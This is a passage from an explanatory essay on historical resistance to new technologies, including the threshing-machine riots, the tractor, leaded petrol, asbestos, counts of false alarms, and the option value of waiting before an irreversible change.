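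Margarine later turned out to pose a real health risk. Manufacturers made liquid vegetable oil solid by adding hydrogen to some of its molecules, a process called partial hydrogenation, which produces trans fats. In 1990, the Dutch researchers Mensink and Katan fed volunteers diets with different types of fat. Trans fats raised the type of cholesterol that contributes to heart disease and lowered the type associated with less heart disease. Larger studies then linked trans fats to heart attacks, and in 2015 American regulators decided that partially hydrogenated oils were no longer generally recognised as safe in food.

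The opponents of 1886 could not have had evidence of harm from trans fats. Margarine was then mostly animal fat, and food companies did not begin to use hydrogenation until about 25 years later. Researchers were only starting to raise concerns about trans fats in the late 1950s, after Congress had repealed the margarine taxes. Dairy farmers had warned that margarine was unhealthy, but their warnings were about dirt and disease in the earlier product made from animal fat.

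### Threshing machines and Captain Swing

A farm labourer in southern England in 1830 had far more to lose than a dairy farmer. After the harvest, workers threshed the grain by beating it with a flail to loosen it from the husks. Caprettini and Voth (2020) report in *Rage against the Machines* that this work provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. They quote a landowner near Canterbury who said that at least fifteen men in his parish could find threshing work until May. A horse-driven threshing machine made each worker about five times as productive, so three men could have done those fifteen men's work. A water-driven machine made each worker about ten times as productive.

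The Scottish engineer Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786. It was expensive and unreliable at first, but spread faster after 1810. In August 1830, after a bad harvest, labourers in Kent began smashing the machines, and the unrest grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Rioters also burned farmhouses, drove out the officials who ran poor relief, and sent threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing", according to the blog Conversable Economist (2019). They attacked 514 machines in the second half of 1830.

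The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences. The courts had 19 people hanged and sent nearly 500 to Australia. Some local magistrates had been more sympathetic. A group in Norfolk advised farmers to stop using the machines, and the government rebuked the magistrates.

Historians had long disagreed about how much the machines contributed to the riots, because labourers had other grievances. Landowners had enclosed common land where the poor used to graze animals, and poor relief was under strain. Caprettini and Voth looked for threshing machines in farm advertisements from 60 regional newspapers and in agricultural surveys, and compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of the parishes where they found no machine and in 26.1% of those where they found one. Winter unemployment was also higher where machines had spread, at 7.6% against 5.5%, while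 summer unemployment was about the same, as one would expect if the machines were taking winter work.

The comparison could still mislead. For example, farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Clay was unlikely to cause riots directly, and before 1830 parishes with heavy soil had been no more or less riotous than others. In 1830, the parishes with heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots.

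This method implies that each extra machine recorded in advertisements caused about 6.5 more riots, which is hard to take literally when the average parish had 0.3. The estimate is probably this high because most machines were never advertised. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, and only 36 of these had advertised one. If advertisements recorded about one machine in nine everywhere, the effect would be nearer 0.7 riots per actual machine. This correction is rough, but the result is more believable and still large.

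Alternatives to farm work mattered too. In the half of the parishes closest to manufacturing towns, the link between machines and riots was about a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was also weaker where landowners had enclosed less land. Caprettini and Voth call these results tentative because the soil method does not work well in smaller samples, but the results fit the idea that people resist a machine more when they have few other ways to make a living. Voth told the American Economic Association that such unrest was like a wildfire, in that there will always be something to set it off and the question is what conditions allowed it to spread.

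The timing suggests that newness was not the main cause. The threshing machine was 44 years old when the riots began, so young labourers in Kent had been born after its invention. Labourers attacked it once it was cheap and common enough to deprive them of their winter wages.

The riots may have slowed mechanization. A 2017 working-paper version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that farmers in areas that had riots adopted machines more slowly for decades, and that inventors there took out fewer patents over the same period. Caprettini and Voth did not repeat this finding in the abstract of the published paper, so it is less secure than their other findings.

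### Horses against tractors

In the United States, the horse trade organised the opposition to the tractor. The historian George Ellenberg describes the campaign in a chapter that Miller reprints in *Book Review Mule South to Tractor South*. Horse breeders, vets, farriers, grain dealers and others founded the Horse Association of America in late 1919 and raised more than $70,000 in its first eight months. Its secretary, Wayne Dinsmore, told members they had been living in "a fool's paradise" while tractor makers won farmers over.

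The association tried to persuade farmers that horses and mules were cheaper than tractors, rather than to ban tractors. One of its leaflets called a mule "the only fool proof tractor ever built" and cited a large Oklahoma ranch that had found tractors three times as expensive as mules. When tractor makers pointed out that their machines could pull heavier equipment, Dinsmore promoted bigger teams of horses. The association held hundreds of demonstrations and, in 1929, mailed more than 106,000 pieces of printed matter.

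Both sides wanted the Department of Agriculture's support. In November 1921, H. C. Taylor, a senior official there, told the association about a study of 286 midwestern farms. The study found that tractors were cheaper to run in 1920, when animal feed was expensive, and that horses were cheaper in 1921. Dinsmore announced that the government had "unreservedly endorsed the horse". Taylor denied it, and tractor makers demanded a correction. They then misrepresented a telegram from the secretary of agriculture as an endorsement of tractors. The department eventually said that both had a place on American farms and that it would collect facts.

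In a newspaper report headed *Motor Age Cause of Farmers Loss*, Dinsmore also complained that farmers were losing grain sales because there were fewer horses to feed, and that land that had fed horses now produced food for people, which lowered food prices. Olmstead and Rhode (2001), in *Reshaping the Landscape*, largely support his argument. Farm horses and mules had eaten the produce of about 22% of American cropland. When tractors replaced these animals, the freed land almost certainly lowered crop and livestock prices. This hurt farmers who sold grain but benefited everyone who bought food.

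He was less careful about the Depression, when he announced that horses were once again the main source of power on midwestern farms. According to Time, he had counted 18 horses at work for every tractor. But one tractor did the work of many horses, and across the country tractors already supplied 40% of farm pulling power in 1930, as Olmstead and Rhode's estimates show:

| Year | Animals (million horsepower) | Tractors (million horsepower) | Tractors' share |
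|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 21.0 | 2.5 | 11% |
| 1930 | 16.5 | 11.0 | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.6 | 25.0 | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.7 | 54.9 | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.0 | 86.3 | 97% |

Farms had more than 25 million horses and mules in 1920 and about 4.1 million in 1954. Tractors first outnumbered them that year, according to Southeast AgNet (2026).

The horse trade objected most loudly to the tractor, but other people lost out too. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that by 1960 the tractor was saving the work of about 1.7 million people a year, equal to 24% of the farm workforce at the time. They also think there would have been at least 956,000 more farms without it. Many of the people who left were moving to better-paid jobs in town, so these figures don't measure how many people the tractor hurt. Still, farm workers had far more at stake than farriers did, and they had no association to send out leaflets on their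 behalf.

### Were farmers too slow to buy tractors?

Only 23% of American farms had a tractor in 1940, although several companies had been making them since at least 1905. This looks like status quo bias, and some economists have thought that farmers were making a mistake. The economic historian Sally Clarke compared the costs of horses and tractors on midwestern corn farms in 1929 and concluded that for every farmer who owned a tractor, another should have bought one but had not. She put much of this down to a lack of credit, which is a problem with banks rather than with farmers' judgement.

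Olmstead and Rhode think that most of the delay in adopting tractors made sense. Early tractors were huge and could plough but not weed between rows of growing plants, so a farmer who bought one still had to keep horses. The first model that could do both went on sale in 1924. Without good air filters, an engine could lose power and need repairs within a year. Manufacturers began fitting rubber tyres in 1932, which made tractors useful for hauling, and by 1938, 95% of new tractors had them. This rapid uptake suggests that farmers readily saw the advantage of a new thing once it worked.

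As tractors spread, the real price of horses also fell by more than half between 1915 and 1925, and feed became cheaper too. This gave farmers who already owned horses even more reason to keep them. Suppose, with invented figures, that a tractor costs $300 a year, including its purchase price spread over its life. A team of horses costs $250 a year to feed and look after, plus $100 a year for its purchase price. A new farmer should choose the tractor, which costs $50 a year less. But a farmer whose horses would now sell for almost nothing would save only $250 a year by giving them up, less than the tractor would cost, and should keep them until they grow old.

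Two farmers with identical land can therefore each prefer what they already have, like the Californian electricity customers, and both can be right. If farmers were clinging to the past, they would have kept breeding horses, whereas if they were only using up the horses they had, breeding would have collapsed long before the horses disappeared. Olmstead and Rhode found such a collapse in six important breeding states, where the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys, which sire mules) typically fell by more than two thirds between about 1915 and the mid-1920s. From then on, horses made up only 15 to 30% of new farm power in most years.

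Manuelli and Seshadri reached a similar conclusion by a different method in *Frictionless Technology Diffusion*. They built a mathematical model of farmers who can rent whatever they need and always choose the most profitable mix of land, workers, horses and tractors. When they ran the model with the actual prices, wages and interest rates from 1910 to 1960, the simulated farmers took up tractors about as slowly as real farmers had.

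Farmers in Manuelli and Seshadri's model held back from buying tractors for two reasons. Tractors in 1920 were much worse than tractors in 1960, and low wages kept horses competitive, because horses need a lot of human labour. Farm wages halved in the early 1930s and doubled in the 1940s, and tractor sales fell and rose with them. When Manuelli and Seshadri held wages at their 1910 level, the model produced about 30% too few tractors by the late 1950s.

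The match is less impressive than it sounds, because Manuelli and Seshadri set up their model to give the right number of tractors relative to output in 1910 and 1960, so only the path between those years tests it. The two studies also disagree about why farmers waited. Olmstead and Rhode treat the price of horses as an important factor, but it hardly matters in Manuelli and Seshadri's model. And a model of the whole country cannot rule out that some farmers were stubborn. But slow adoption alone is clearly poor evidence of bias, since unbiased farmers might have been just as slow.

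Some farmers kept horses for reasons other than money. Of the 314,000 horses and mules that disappeared from American farms in 1940, only 6% went to federally inspected slaughterhouses, although farmers could have sold more for meat. Olmstead and Rhode think many people were attached to their animals. Cohen would have understood this attachment, which must have slowed the move to machines a little.

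### The tomato harvester

In California, the argument over the tomato harvester was about who had paid for it. Researchers at the University of California, Davis, developed the machine during the 1950s and early 1960s, along with a tomato tough enough to withstand it. The harvester pulls up whole plants, shakes off the fruit and carries it past workers who remove the bad tomatoes (de la Peña, 2013). Growers had relied on Mexican workers who came under the bracero programme, a government scheme that ended at the end of 1964. They then faced higher wages, and within about five years machines were harvesting nearly all the tomatoes grown for canning.

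In the early 1960s, about 45,000 workers picked about 2 million tons of these tomatoes a year by hand. By 2000, about 5,000 workers sorted about 11 million tons. The number of growers fell from around 4,000 to around 600 in a decade, because only large farms could use the machine profitably.

In 1979, a legal aid group sued the university on behalf of nearly 20 farmworkers. According to CapRadio, they claimed that the university had used public money to build machines that put thousands of people out of work, and that several of its regents had profited personally. They wanted a public university to consider farmworkers and small farmers when it chose what to research, not to have the harvester destroyed. A trial judge partly agreed in 1987, but an appeal court reversed the ruling two years later. The university had meanwhile set up a Small Farm Center, a decision UC Davis attributes to the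 bad publicity.

The economists Schmitz and Seckler made the best-known estimate of the harvester's overall effect in 1970. According to Choices, they put the gross return to society from developing it at around 1,000%, far more than the possible losses to workers and to small farms that closed. Consumers got cheaper tomatoes, and canneries hired more people to process the larger crop, so the total effect on jobs is uncertain. But the pickers who lost their work received no compensation. One farmworker quoted in Science for the People's *No Hands Touch the Land* recalled that growers killed and ate their horses when tractors arrived, and he thought that might be "a kinder end" than what awaited the workers.

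Fears about farm machines were also sometimes exaggerated. Martin (2024), in *Can U.S. Farm Workers Be Replaced by Machines?*, describes a large 1970 study for the US Department of Labor that predicted growers would need no seasonal workers within ten years. More than fifty years later, growers still hire a great many, because most fresh fruit and vegetables are harder to harvest by machine than canning tomatoes.

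### Why a loser may be right to resist

Juma attributes resistance to more than money. Steven Overly, a journalist who interviewed him, reports his view that an innovation often means losing part of one's identity or way of life. The leading farm journal of the American South, for example, protested that horses and mules would not leave the earth on the orders of "any mere inventor". Juma also thinks people resist more when they expect a few to get the benefits while many bear the risks. The labourers of 1830 had good reason to expect this. Caprettini and Voth note that threshing machines raised landowners' profits and lowered labourers' share of income, and that the jobs the machines created went largely to women and boys.

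Distrust strengthens resistance to new technologies. Dinsmore's leaflets appealed to farmers who already resented big corporations and did not want to depend on them for fuel and spare parts. Shoppers who had bought margarine labelled as butter had reason to doubt anything else its makers told them.

Juma's theory is hard to disprove because "loss" can cover almost anything, including income, status, identity and habits. The theory is most convincing where someone has measured the loss separately from the opposition, as Caprettini and Voth did with winter unemployment.

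In *Technological Inertia in Economic History* (1992) and later work, the economic historian Joel Mokyr argues that people who lose from a new technology usually can't stop it through the market. A farmer who threshes by machine can sell grain more cheaply, and buyers don't consider what happened to the men who threshed by hand. The losers therefore have to use laws, guild rules, courts or violence. Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics for work on the conditions for lasting technological progress, thinks Britain industrialised first partly because its government usually took the innovators' side.

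Political power helps explain why the methods differed so much. Dairy farmers, who had votes in many states, got Congress to tax margarine for 64 years. English labourers, who had no vote, burned barns. The dairy farmers had a weaker complaint than the labourers but did far better, so success depended more on political power than on the strength of the case.

Resistance can be rational even when society as a whole gains. Suppose a harvester saves each of 10,000 households $2 a year on food and costs each of 50 pickers $200 a year in wages. The households gain $20,000 and the pickers lose $10,000, so the net gain is $10,000 a year. Each picker would sensibly give up as much as $200 a year to stop the machine, while no household would give up more than $2 to defend it. The pickers are therefore more likely to organise.

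Each household could pay $1 to compensate the pickers fully and still be better off. Economists often call a change an improvement if the winners *could* compensate the losers in this way, whether or not they do. But once the machine is in the fields, the households have no need to pay, so the pickers have good reason to doubt a promise of compensation.

Self-interest explains less about why any single person joins in. Suppose that a protest by all 50 pickers has a one in ten chance of keeping the machine out for a year, which makes it worth $20 to each of them. If one person's presence changes that chance by only 0.2 percentage points, joining is worth just 40 cents to that person. He or she would do better to stay at home and let the others take the risk. The Swing rioters risked hanging, so they must also have been moved by something other than such a small gain, such as anger, loyalty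 or pressure from their neighbours. Crowds sometimes forced reluctant men to join them.

The reversal test would miss most of this, because it is about whether a change would be good overall, and the picker's complaint is about who bears the losses. A better test is whether full and reliable compensation would end the picker's objection. Someone who would take the money was defending an income, while someone who would refuse it may be defending a way of life, as Cohen would, or may have status quo bias. Nobody made the labourers of 1830 such an offer, so we can't tell how many would have accepted it.

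## Does history show that resistance to new technology is usually mistaken?

Coffee, margarine and farm machines all prevailed in the end. People also greeted novels, electricity, radio and much else with alarm, and the collapse they feared did not come. These cases could suggest that today's alarms deserve little weight too. That argument is inductive, meaning that it predicts a new case from a run of old ones, so it is only as reliable as the list of old cases it draws on.

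### The argument from past alarms

Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, explains why alarm about new technology keeps recurring. In 1941, the American paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she had studied were severely addicted to crime and horror on the radio and in films. She wrote that many of them consumed it "much as a chronic alcoholic does drink". Many parents today would be delighted to see a child listen to a radio play instead of using a phone. Critics in ancient Greece had worried about writing, and critics in the eighteenth century had worried about a mania for novels. After Preston's report, critics worried about comics, television and video games.

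Orben describes a cycle with four stages. People notice that a new technology is taking up children's time and blame it for some trend that already troubles them, such as youth crime. Politicians gain by standing up to the companies involved, and they ask scientists for answers. The scientists have no general theory to build on, so they start again with the same basic questions others asked about the previous technology. Before they can answer them, a newer technology arrives and people worry about that instead.

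Several writers apply this record to AI. Bailey (2023), in *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research*, lists failed predictions of famine, mass extinction and nuclear war and concludes that fears about AI "should be taken with a grain of salt". *How Humanity Has Always Feared Change*, a 2025 editorial, says more gently that "AI follows a similar path as earlier technological shifts". *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip* (2026) argues more narrowly that at least some ethical concerns about AI may fade with familiarity, as earlier panics about cameras and privacy did.

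The argument is partly right, because alarm is weak evidence of danger when people raise it about nearly every new technology. Suppose that one new technology in ten is seriously harmful. If people panic about all of them, their panic gives us no information, and the chance of serious harm is still 10%. If they panic about every harmful technology but only half of the harmless ones, the chance that a technology they panic about is seriously harmful rises to just 18%.

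But discounting the alarm takes us back to 10%, not to zero. A smoke detector that rings every day is no evidence either way about whether the house is on fire. To conclude that a feared technology is probably harmless, we need to know how often feared technologies have turned out to be harmless.

Orben doesn't give that number. She thinks a panic usually ends because a newer technology distracts people, not because anyone has settled whether the fear was justified. The end of a panic therefore doesn't show that the fear was mistaken. She also expects that people will sooner or later invent some seriously harmful technologies.

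Bailey's examples are also weaker evidence than they look. Most of them are about population, wildlife and oil supplies, not new technologies. The exception is Bertrand Russell, who in 1963 put the odds at about three to one that nuclear war would end humanity by 2000. Our survival is evidence against his estimate, but even if the estimate was correct, humanity had about a one in four chance of surviving. If people are as bad at foresight as Bailey says, that is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of safety.

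### Who makes the lists?

People who collect examples of foolish resistance usually start from technologies that are still in use. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* (2023) calls old complaints about the corruption of youth "entertaining to review" and cites Socrates' worry that writing would make people forgetful. His worry is funny because we all read and write now. A factory inspector's warning about asbestos rarely appears on such lists because she was right, so we think of it as public health rather than resistance to technology.

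Looking only at technologies still in use can make past alarm seem mistaken more often than it was. Suppose that 100 new technologies cause alarm and that the alarm is justified for 40 of them. Society abandons 30 of the harmful ones and keeps the other 10. Someone who later studies only the remaining 70 will find that the alarm was mistaken for 60 of them, or 86%, although it was mistaken for only 60% of the original 100.

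Other authors select cases in which the warnings were right. *Warnings*, a book by Richard Clarke and R. P. Eddy, is about people who saw disasters coming. Bayesian Investor (2018), a blogger, praises the choice of cases but complains that Clarke and Eddy never properly explain how they made it. In 2001, the European Environment Agency published *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*, a collection of case histories about hazards. Hansen and Tickner write in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter of the second volume, that every case in the first was a warning that people had failed to act on in time. The editors had invited industry to submit examples of needless precaution, but no suitable ones emerged.

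Warnings that proved right show what a correct warning looked like when it was new, and how easily people at the time could have mistaken it for another panic. But we can't use these cases alone to estimate how often warnings are right.

### Leaded petrol

In the early 1920s, the General Motors chemist Thomas Midgley found that adding a lead compound to petrol stopped engines from knocking, which happens when fuel ignites too early. Needleman and Gee, in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'*, date the first warning to 1922, when a chemistry professor told the US Public Health Service that lead dust would probably linger in busy streets. Midgley replied that the company had considered the question seriously, though it had no experimental data, and he was confident that the average street would contain too little lead to detect.

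In October 1924, five workers at a plant in New Jersey died of lead poisoning within about a week, some after violent hallucinations. New York banned leaded petrol, and the Surgeon General called a conference for May 1925. At the conference, the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson predicted that the poisoning would develop so gradually that nearly everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public and the government noticed. Frank Howard of the Ethyl Corporation, which made the lead additive, called the additive an "apparent gift of God" and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments.

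A committee of scientists then spent seven months studying 252 drivers, garage attendants and other workers. It found no good grounds for a ban, but warned that longer exposure might reveal harm and urged the government to keep investigating. The Public Health Service never did, and for the next forty years the industry paid for all the research on the additive.

The industry's leading expert, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead in the body was natural because he found it even in workers who didn't handle the additive and in farmers in a remote Mexican village. In 1965, the geochemist Clair Patterson showed that modern people carried hundreds of times more lead than their pre-industrial ancestors, so Kehoe had only been comparing contaminated people with each other.

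In 1973, 51 years after the first warning, the US government ordered refiners to reduce lead in petrol. It did so to protect health and also because lead ruins the catalytic converters that carmakers were starting to install. The country finished removing lead from petrol in 1995. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. Needleman and Gee cite a combined analysis of seven studies in which children with 10 micrograms per decilitre scored about six IQ points lower than children with less than 1.

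Warnings about leaded petrol turned out to be right, but in 1950 they could have been included in a list of foolish panics. Newspapers had printed lurid headlines about "mad gas", experts had investigated and found no reason for a ban, and millions of people had driven on leaded petrol for 25 years without any obvious disaster. It is hard to know which of the warnings on today's lists will also turn out to be right.

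### Asbestos

Asbestos took even longer. In 1898, Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first female factory inspectors, reported that asbestos dust was injuring workers' lungs and that its particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. Gee and Greenberg, in *Asbestos*, also describe a patient who told a London doctor, Montague Murray, that ten people had been working in his room when he started and that he was the only one still alive. Murray told a government inquiry about this in 1906, but nobody checked the story, and the inquiry left asbestos off its list of causes of industrial disease. That year, a French inspector reported about 50 deaths among women who worked with asbestos textiles.

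By 1918, American and Canadian insurers were refusing to cover asbestos workers. British officials waited until 1930 for a proper study, which covered 363 workers. It found asbestosis, a scarring of the lungs, in 66% of those who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years and in none of those with less than four years' exposure. This was probably an underestimate, because the investigators examined only current workers and so missed those who had left because they were ill. Britain introduced dust controls in 1931 but prosecuted only two firms or individuals under them before 1969.

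The link between asbestos and cancer emerged slowly. In 1955, the epidemiologist Richard Doll reported that long-serving workers at one factory had ten times the usual risk of lung cancer. Five years later, researchers in South Africa tied asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen. Mesothelioma can follow a few months of exposure but takes about 40 years to appear, so thirty years of apparently safe use would have revealed almost nothing about that risk.

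*Asbestos and disease* (Järvholm and Burdorf, 2024) dates the first asbestos bans to the early 1970s, and governments have been introducing broader bans since the 1980s. Germany banned asbestos in 1993, according to *Asbestos-Related Disorders in Germany*. Gee and Greenberg estimate the eventual toll in the European Union at 250,000 to 400,000 deaths over about 35 years.

The length of the delay depends on what counts as a warning. Järvholm and Burdorf start counting in the 1930s rather than with Deane. An official in 1906 had a few observations and one patient's story. That evidence would not have justified a ban, but it did justify tracing the other nine people from the patient's workroom, which would have taken very little effort.

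### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Lead and asbestos show that alarm can be right, but two cases aren't enough to estimate how often it is. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) attempted a more systematic assessment in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature and interviewed experts for cases in which somebody had accused regulators of acting on a false alarm. They found 88 and compared each accusation with the scientific evidence.

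They called a case a genuine false alarm only if regulators had acted on a suspected risk and later evidence showed, with at least "high confidence", that the risk did not exist. They took that phrase from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, where it means a probability of at least 67%. The full list in Hansen and Tickner's chapter breaks down as follows:

| Verdict | Cases | Example |
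|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Second-hand smoke and lung cancer |
| Evidence still unsettled | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without any regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would raise another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Only two of the four genuine false alarms were about a technology. American regulators put a warning label on the sweetener saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that it doesn't in humans. The regulators also held back food irradiation, which uses radiation to kill germs, after animal studies whose findings later reviews did not confirm.

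The other two were about natural threats. In 1971, officials had farmers plant extra maize because they expected a crop disease to return in force. In 1976, the government vaccinated 40 million Americans against a swine flu epidemic that never came. Doctors reported 107 cases of a rare nerve disease during the campaign, six of them fatal, and the disease was more common among vaccinated people. The authorities' mistake with the vaccine was to rush out a new product, not to resist one.

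Hansen and colleagues count only four false alarms in 88 cases and conclude that concern about false alarms is no reasonable argument against precaution, but their figures don't support so strong a conclusion. MMR, one of the most notorious false alarms of recent decades, isn't among the four only because no government restricted the vaccine. Leaving it out makes sense in a study of regulation, but the resulting count doesn't show how often public alarm is justified. If all the unregulated and unsettled cases were false alarms, the total would be 47 of 88, or 53%, instead of 5%. The real number must be somewhere in between. Some of the unregulated alarms were correct, such as the one about the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that caused serious infections. Some of the unsettled ones look increasingly like mistakes. *Imaginary Hazards, Imaginary Cures*, in Issues in Science and Technology,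 reports that more careful studies failed to confirm the early claims linking mobile phones to brain cancer.

Cox (2007) argues in *Regulatory False Positives* that the study also exaggerates the number of real risks. He objects that Hansen and colleagues treat disputed statistical links as proven causes, and regulators' deliberately cautious upper estimates as true values. He says even a risk that doesn't exist could count as real on such criteria. Some of the study's verdicts do look generous, such as classing the flavour enhancer monosodium glutamate as a real risk although food regulators generally consider it safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases differently.

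The choice of cases also limits the study. Most came from a few books, several by critics of regulation, so it is significant that many of the critics' own examples, including acid rain and the ozone layer, turned out to be real problems. But the list omits warnings that everybody accepts and false alarms that everybody has forgotten, so the study can't show what share of all warnings are true.

Mazur, in *True Warnings and False Alarms* (2004), came closer to a fair count. He took 31 public controversies about technology and health from a list Edward Lawless had published in 1977, and judged them a generation later. Lawless chose his cases before those judgments were made, so he couldn't have selected them to fit. According to Resources' review of the book, Mazur found that 18 of the warnings were valid and 13 were not.

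That is 58%, although with so few cases the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 41% to 74%. The figure covers health warnings that became public controversies between 1948 and 1971, not fears that novels or radio would corrupt the young. Still, it is hard to reconcile with the claim that alarm about technology is usually mistaken.

Mazur also found that valid warnings came more often from ordinary research at a recognised scientific institution than from a government official or a campaign group. Warnings were also more likely to be true when other health scares were not already in the news. The amount of publicity made no difference. This suggests judging a new warning by its source and evidence, instead of assuming that every warning has the average chance of being right.

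### The cost of heeding a warning

A count of warnings leaves out what people lose by acting on them. Doctors can eventually count the victims of a harmful product that stays on the market, but when people abandon a useful product, those it would have helped don't know that they missed out. The European Environment Agency's *Conclusions* to the first *Late Lessons* volume acknowledge that regulators have to weigh the harm of being too restrictive against the harm of being too permissive, but the volume's case histories were all about regulators being too permissive.

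The 11 unregulated alarms include one about Bendectin, a drug for morning sickness. Its maker withdrew it in the United States in 1983 because of lawsuits over birth defects, which later research did not link to the drug. American women had to wait until 2013 for regulators to approve the same combination of ingredients under another name. Because no regulator had banned Bendectin, those thirty years don't count as a regulatory mistake.

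Resistance to nuclear power may have done much more harm. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, a guest essay in Scientific American, blames fear of radiation for an energy policy based on coal, and says the resulting air pollution has killed hundreds of thousands of people. Hansen and Tickner reply that money did more than fear to stop American reactors from being built. By late 1975, more than three years before the accident at Three Mile Island, utilities had deferred 122 of 191 planned plants and cancelled nine. Hansen and Tickner make a good case that fear wasn't the main cause at that point, but they judge nuclear power by its own accidents, waste and costs, and say little about the people who died because coal was burned instead. If fear accounted for even a small part of the switch to coal, it may have caused more deaths than most of the hazards on their list.

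### When a warning changes the outcome

A technology's later success doesn't prove its critics wrong if they made it safer, though people often cite it as proof. In the 1970s, scientists found that nitrites, which manufacturers add to bacon to prevent botulism, can form chemicals that cause cancer. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture made producers use less nitrite and add a form of vitamin C or a similar compound, which hinders the reaction. Within a year of the start of monitoring, nearly all bacon was free of detectable levels of the dangerous chemicals. Two writers later called the concern one of the "greatest unfounded health scares of recent times", but we can't judge from bacon made after these changes whether the critics were right about the bacon of 1977.

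The same goes for the ozone layer, which some writers also listed as a false alarm. Midgley had also helped to invent the gases that were destroying it, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. People still have refrigerators, which now use other gases. A successful warning can look like a false alarm in hindsight, because in both cases the industry may thrive and the predicted disaster doesn't happen.

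### What survivors cannot record

The historical record is least informative about the worst possible outcome. No society can look back on a technology that wiped it out, so any society that studies its past will find that every prediction of its own extinction has been wrong. According to Jaureguy's review, *Fooled by the Winners* applies this kind of argument about survivorship bias to the future of humanity.

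If 1,000 planets each developed ten technologies, and each technology had a 10% chance of killing everybody on its planet, about 350 planets would survive all ten. Their historians would find ten alarms and no extinctions, just as they would if the technologies had been harmless. Survival may still be some evidence of safety, since more planets survive when the risks are low, and philosophers disagree about how much weight to give it.

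Even taken at face value, our survival so far rules out only fairly high risks. If each of 100 technologies had carried a 3% risk of extinction, we would still have had about a one in 20 chance of surviving them all, and a 3% risk from the next one would be enormous.

History is better evidence about disasters that leave survivors than about disasters that leave none. No new technology has suddenly killed a tenth of humanity. Survivors would have written about such a disaster, so the lack of any record is good evidence that disasters of this kind have been rare. How far this evidence applies to AI depends on whether AI resembles past technologies.

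### A fair count

To find out how often resistance is mistaken, researchers would need a list of warnings drawn up before anyone knew the results. Lawless's list is a good model, but it covers only warnings that attracted public attention. A better list might take every warning about a new technology in a sample of newspapers and scientific journals from a given year. It would include warnings that nobody heeded and warnings about technologies that people abandoned.

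The researchers would also need a standard for judging whether a warning was right. "Radio is bad for children" is too vague to score, but Deane's claim that asbestos dust injures the lungs is specific enough. They should require equally strong evidence to call a warning true or false, and leave the rest undecided. They would have to record what people did in response to each warning, because a hazard that someone removed is different from one that never existed.

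Finally, they would have to weigh each case by how much was at stake. In a simple tally, an unnecessary label on saccharin and seventy years of leaded petrol each count as one error. Suppose nine warnings out of ten are false, acting on any warning costs $1 billion, and acting on the true one prevents $50 billion of harm. Heeding all ten would cost $10 billion and save $50 billion. If each precaution cost $10 billion instead, heeding them all would be a mistake, even though the share of true warnings would be the same.

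## When is it rational to hold back from a change that cannot be undone?

A person who expects a new technology to do good may still be right to wait before adopting it if its effects can't be undone, because a mistake that people can correct does less damage than one they are stuck with. Congress was able to drop the warning label on saccharin once scientists had cleared the sweetener, but nobody could restore the IQ points that children in the 1960s lost to leaded petrol. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open until more is known *option value*.

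### The value of waiting

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher worked out the idea in a 1974 paper on preserving wild land. Claude Henry reached it separately that year. His paper *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) used the example of a motorway around Paris that could destroy public forests.

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates the argument in its simplest form. Someone must decide whether to develop a piece of land now. Development is permanent, but if they leave the land alone, they can decide again later, when they will know how much it is worth wild and how much developed.

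Let *W* be the later value of the wild land and *D* the later value of the developed land. A planner who ignores the chance to learn compares the two averages and picks the higher one. A planner who expects to learn will find out both values first and then pick the higher. The difference is the option value:

Option value = E[max(*W*, *D*)] − max(E[*W*], E[*D*])

Here E means the average over all possible futures. The option value is never negative, because someone who has learned more can still do what they would have done anyway. It also doesn't depend on a dislike of risk. Fisher admits that generations of cost-benefit analysts, himself included, have simply used the averages.

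Suppose a new technology has an 80% chance of being safe and worth +10 in each of two periods, and a 20% chance of being harmful and worth −30 in each. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = +2 per period.

If adoption is permanent, adopting now is worth +4 over the two periods. If people who wait one period learn whether the technology is safe, they gain nothing in the first period, but in the second they adopt it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = +8 on average. They should therefore wait, even though they expect the technology to do good. Fisher's formula gives an option value of 8 − 2 = 6.

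Changing any one of the assumptions can reverse the answer:

| Situation | Adopt now | Wait one period | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adoption is permanent and waiting reveals the truth | +4 | +8 | Wait |
| People can abandon the technology after one period | +10 | +8 | Adopt now |
| Adoption is permanent and waiting teaches nothing | +4 | +2 | Adopt now |
| Adoption is permanent, waiting reveals the truth, but delay costs 5 | +4 | +3 | Adopt now |

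In the second row, people gain 2 on average in the first period and then keep the technology only if it is safe, which adds 8. So waiting is better only if adoption is hard to reverse, people will learn something useful in the meantime, and they don't lose too much by delaying.

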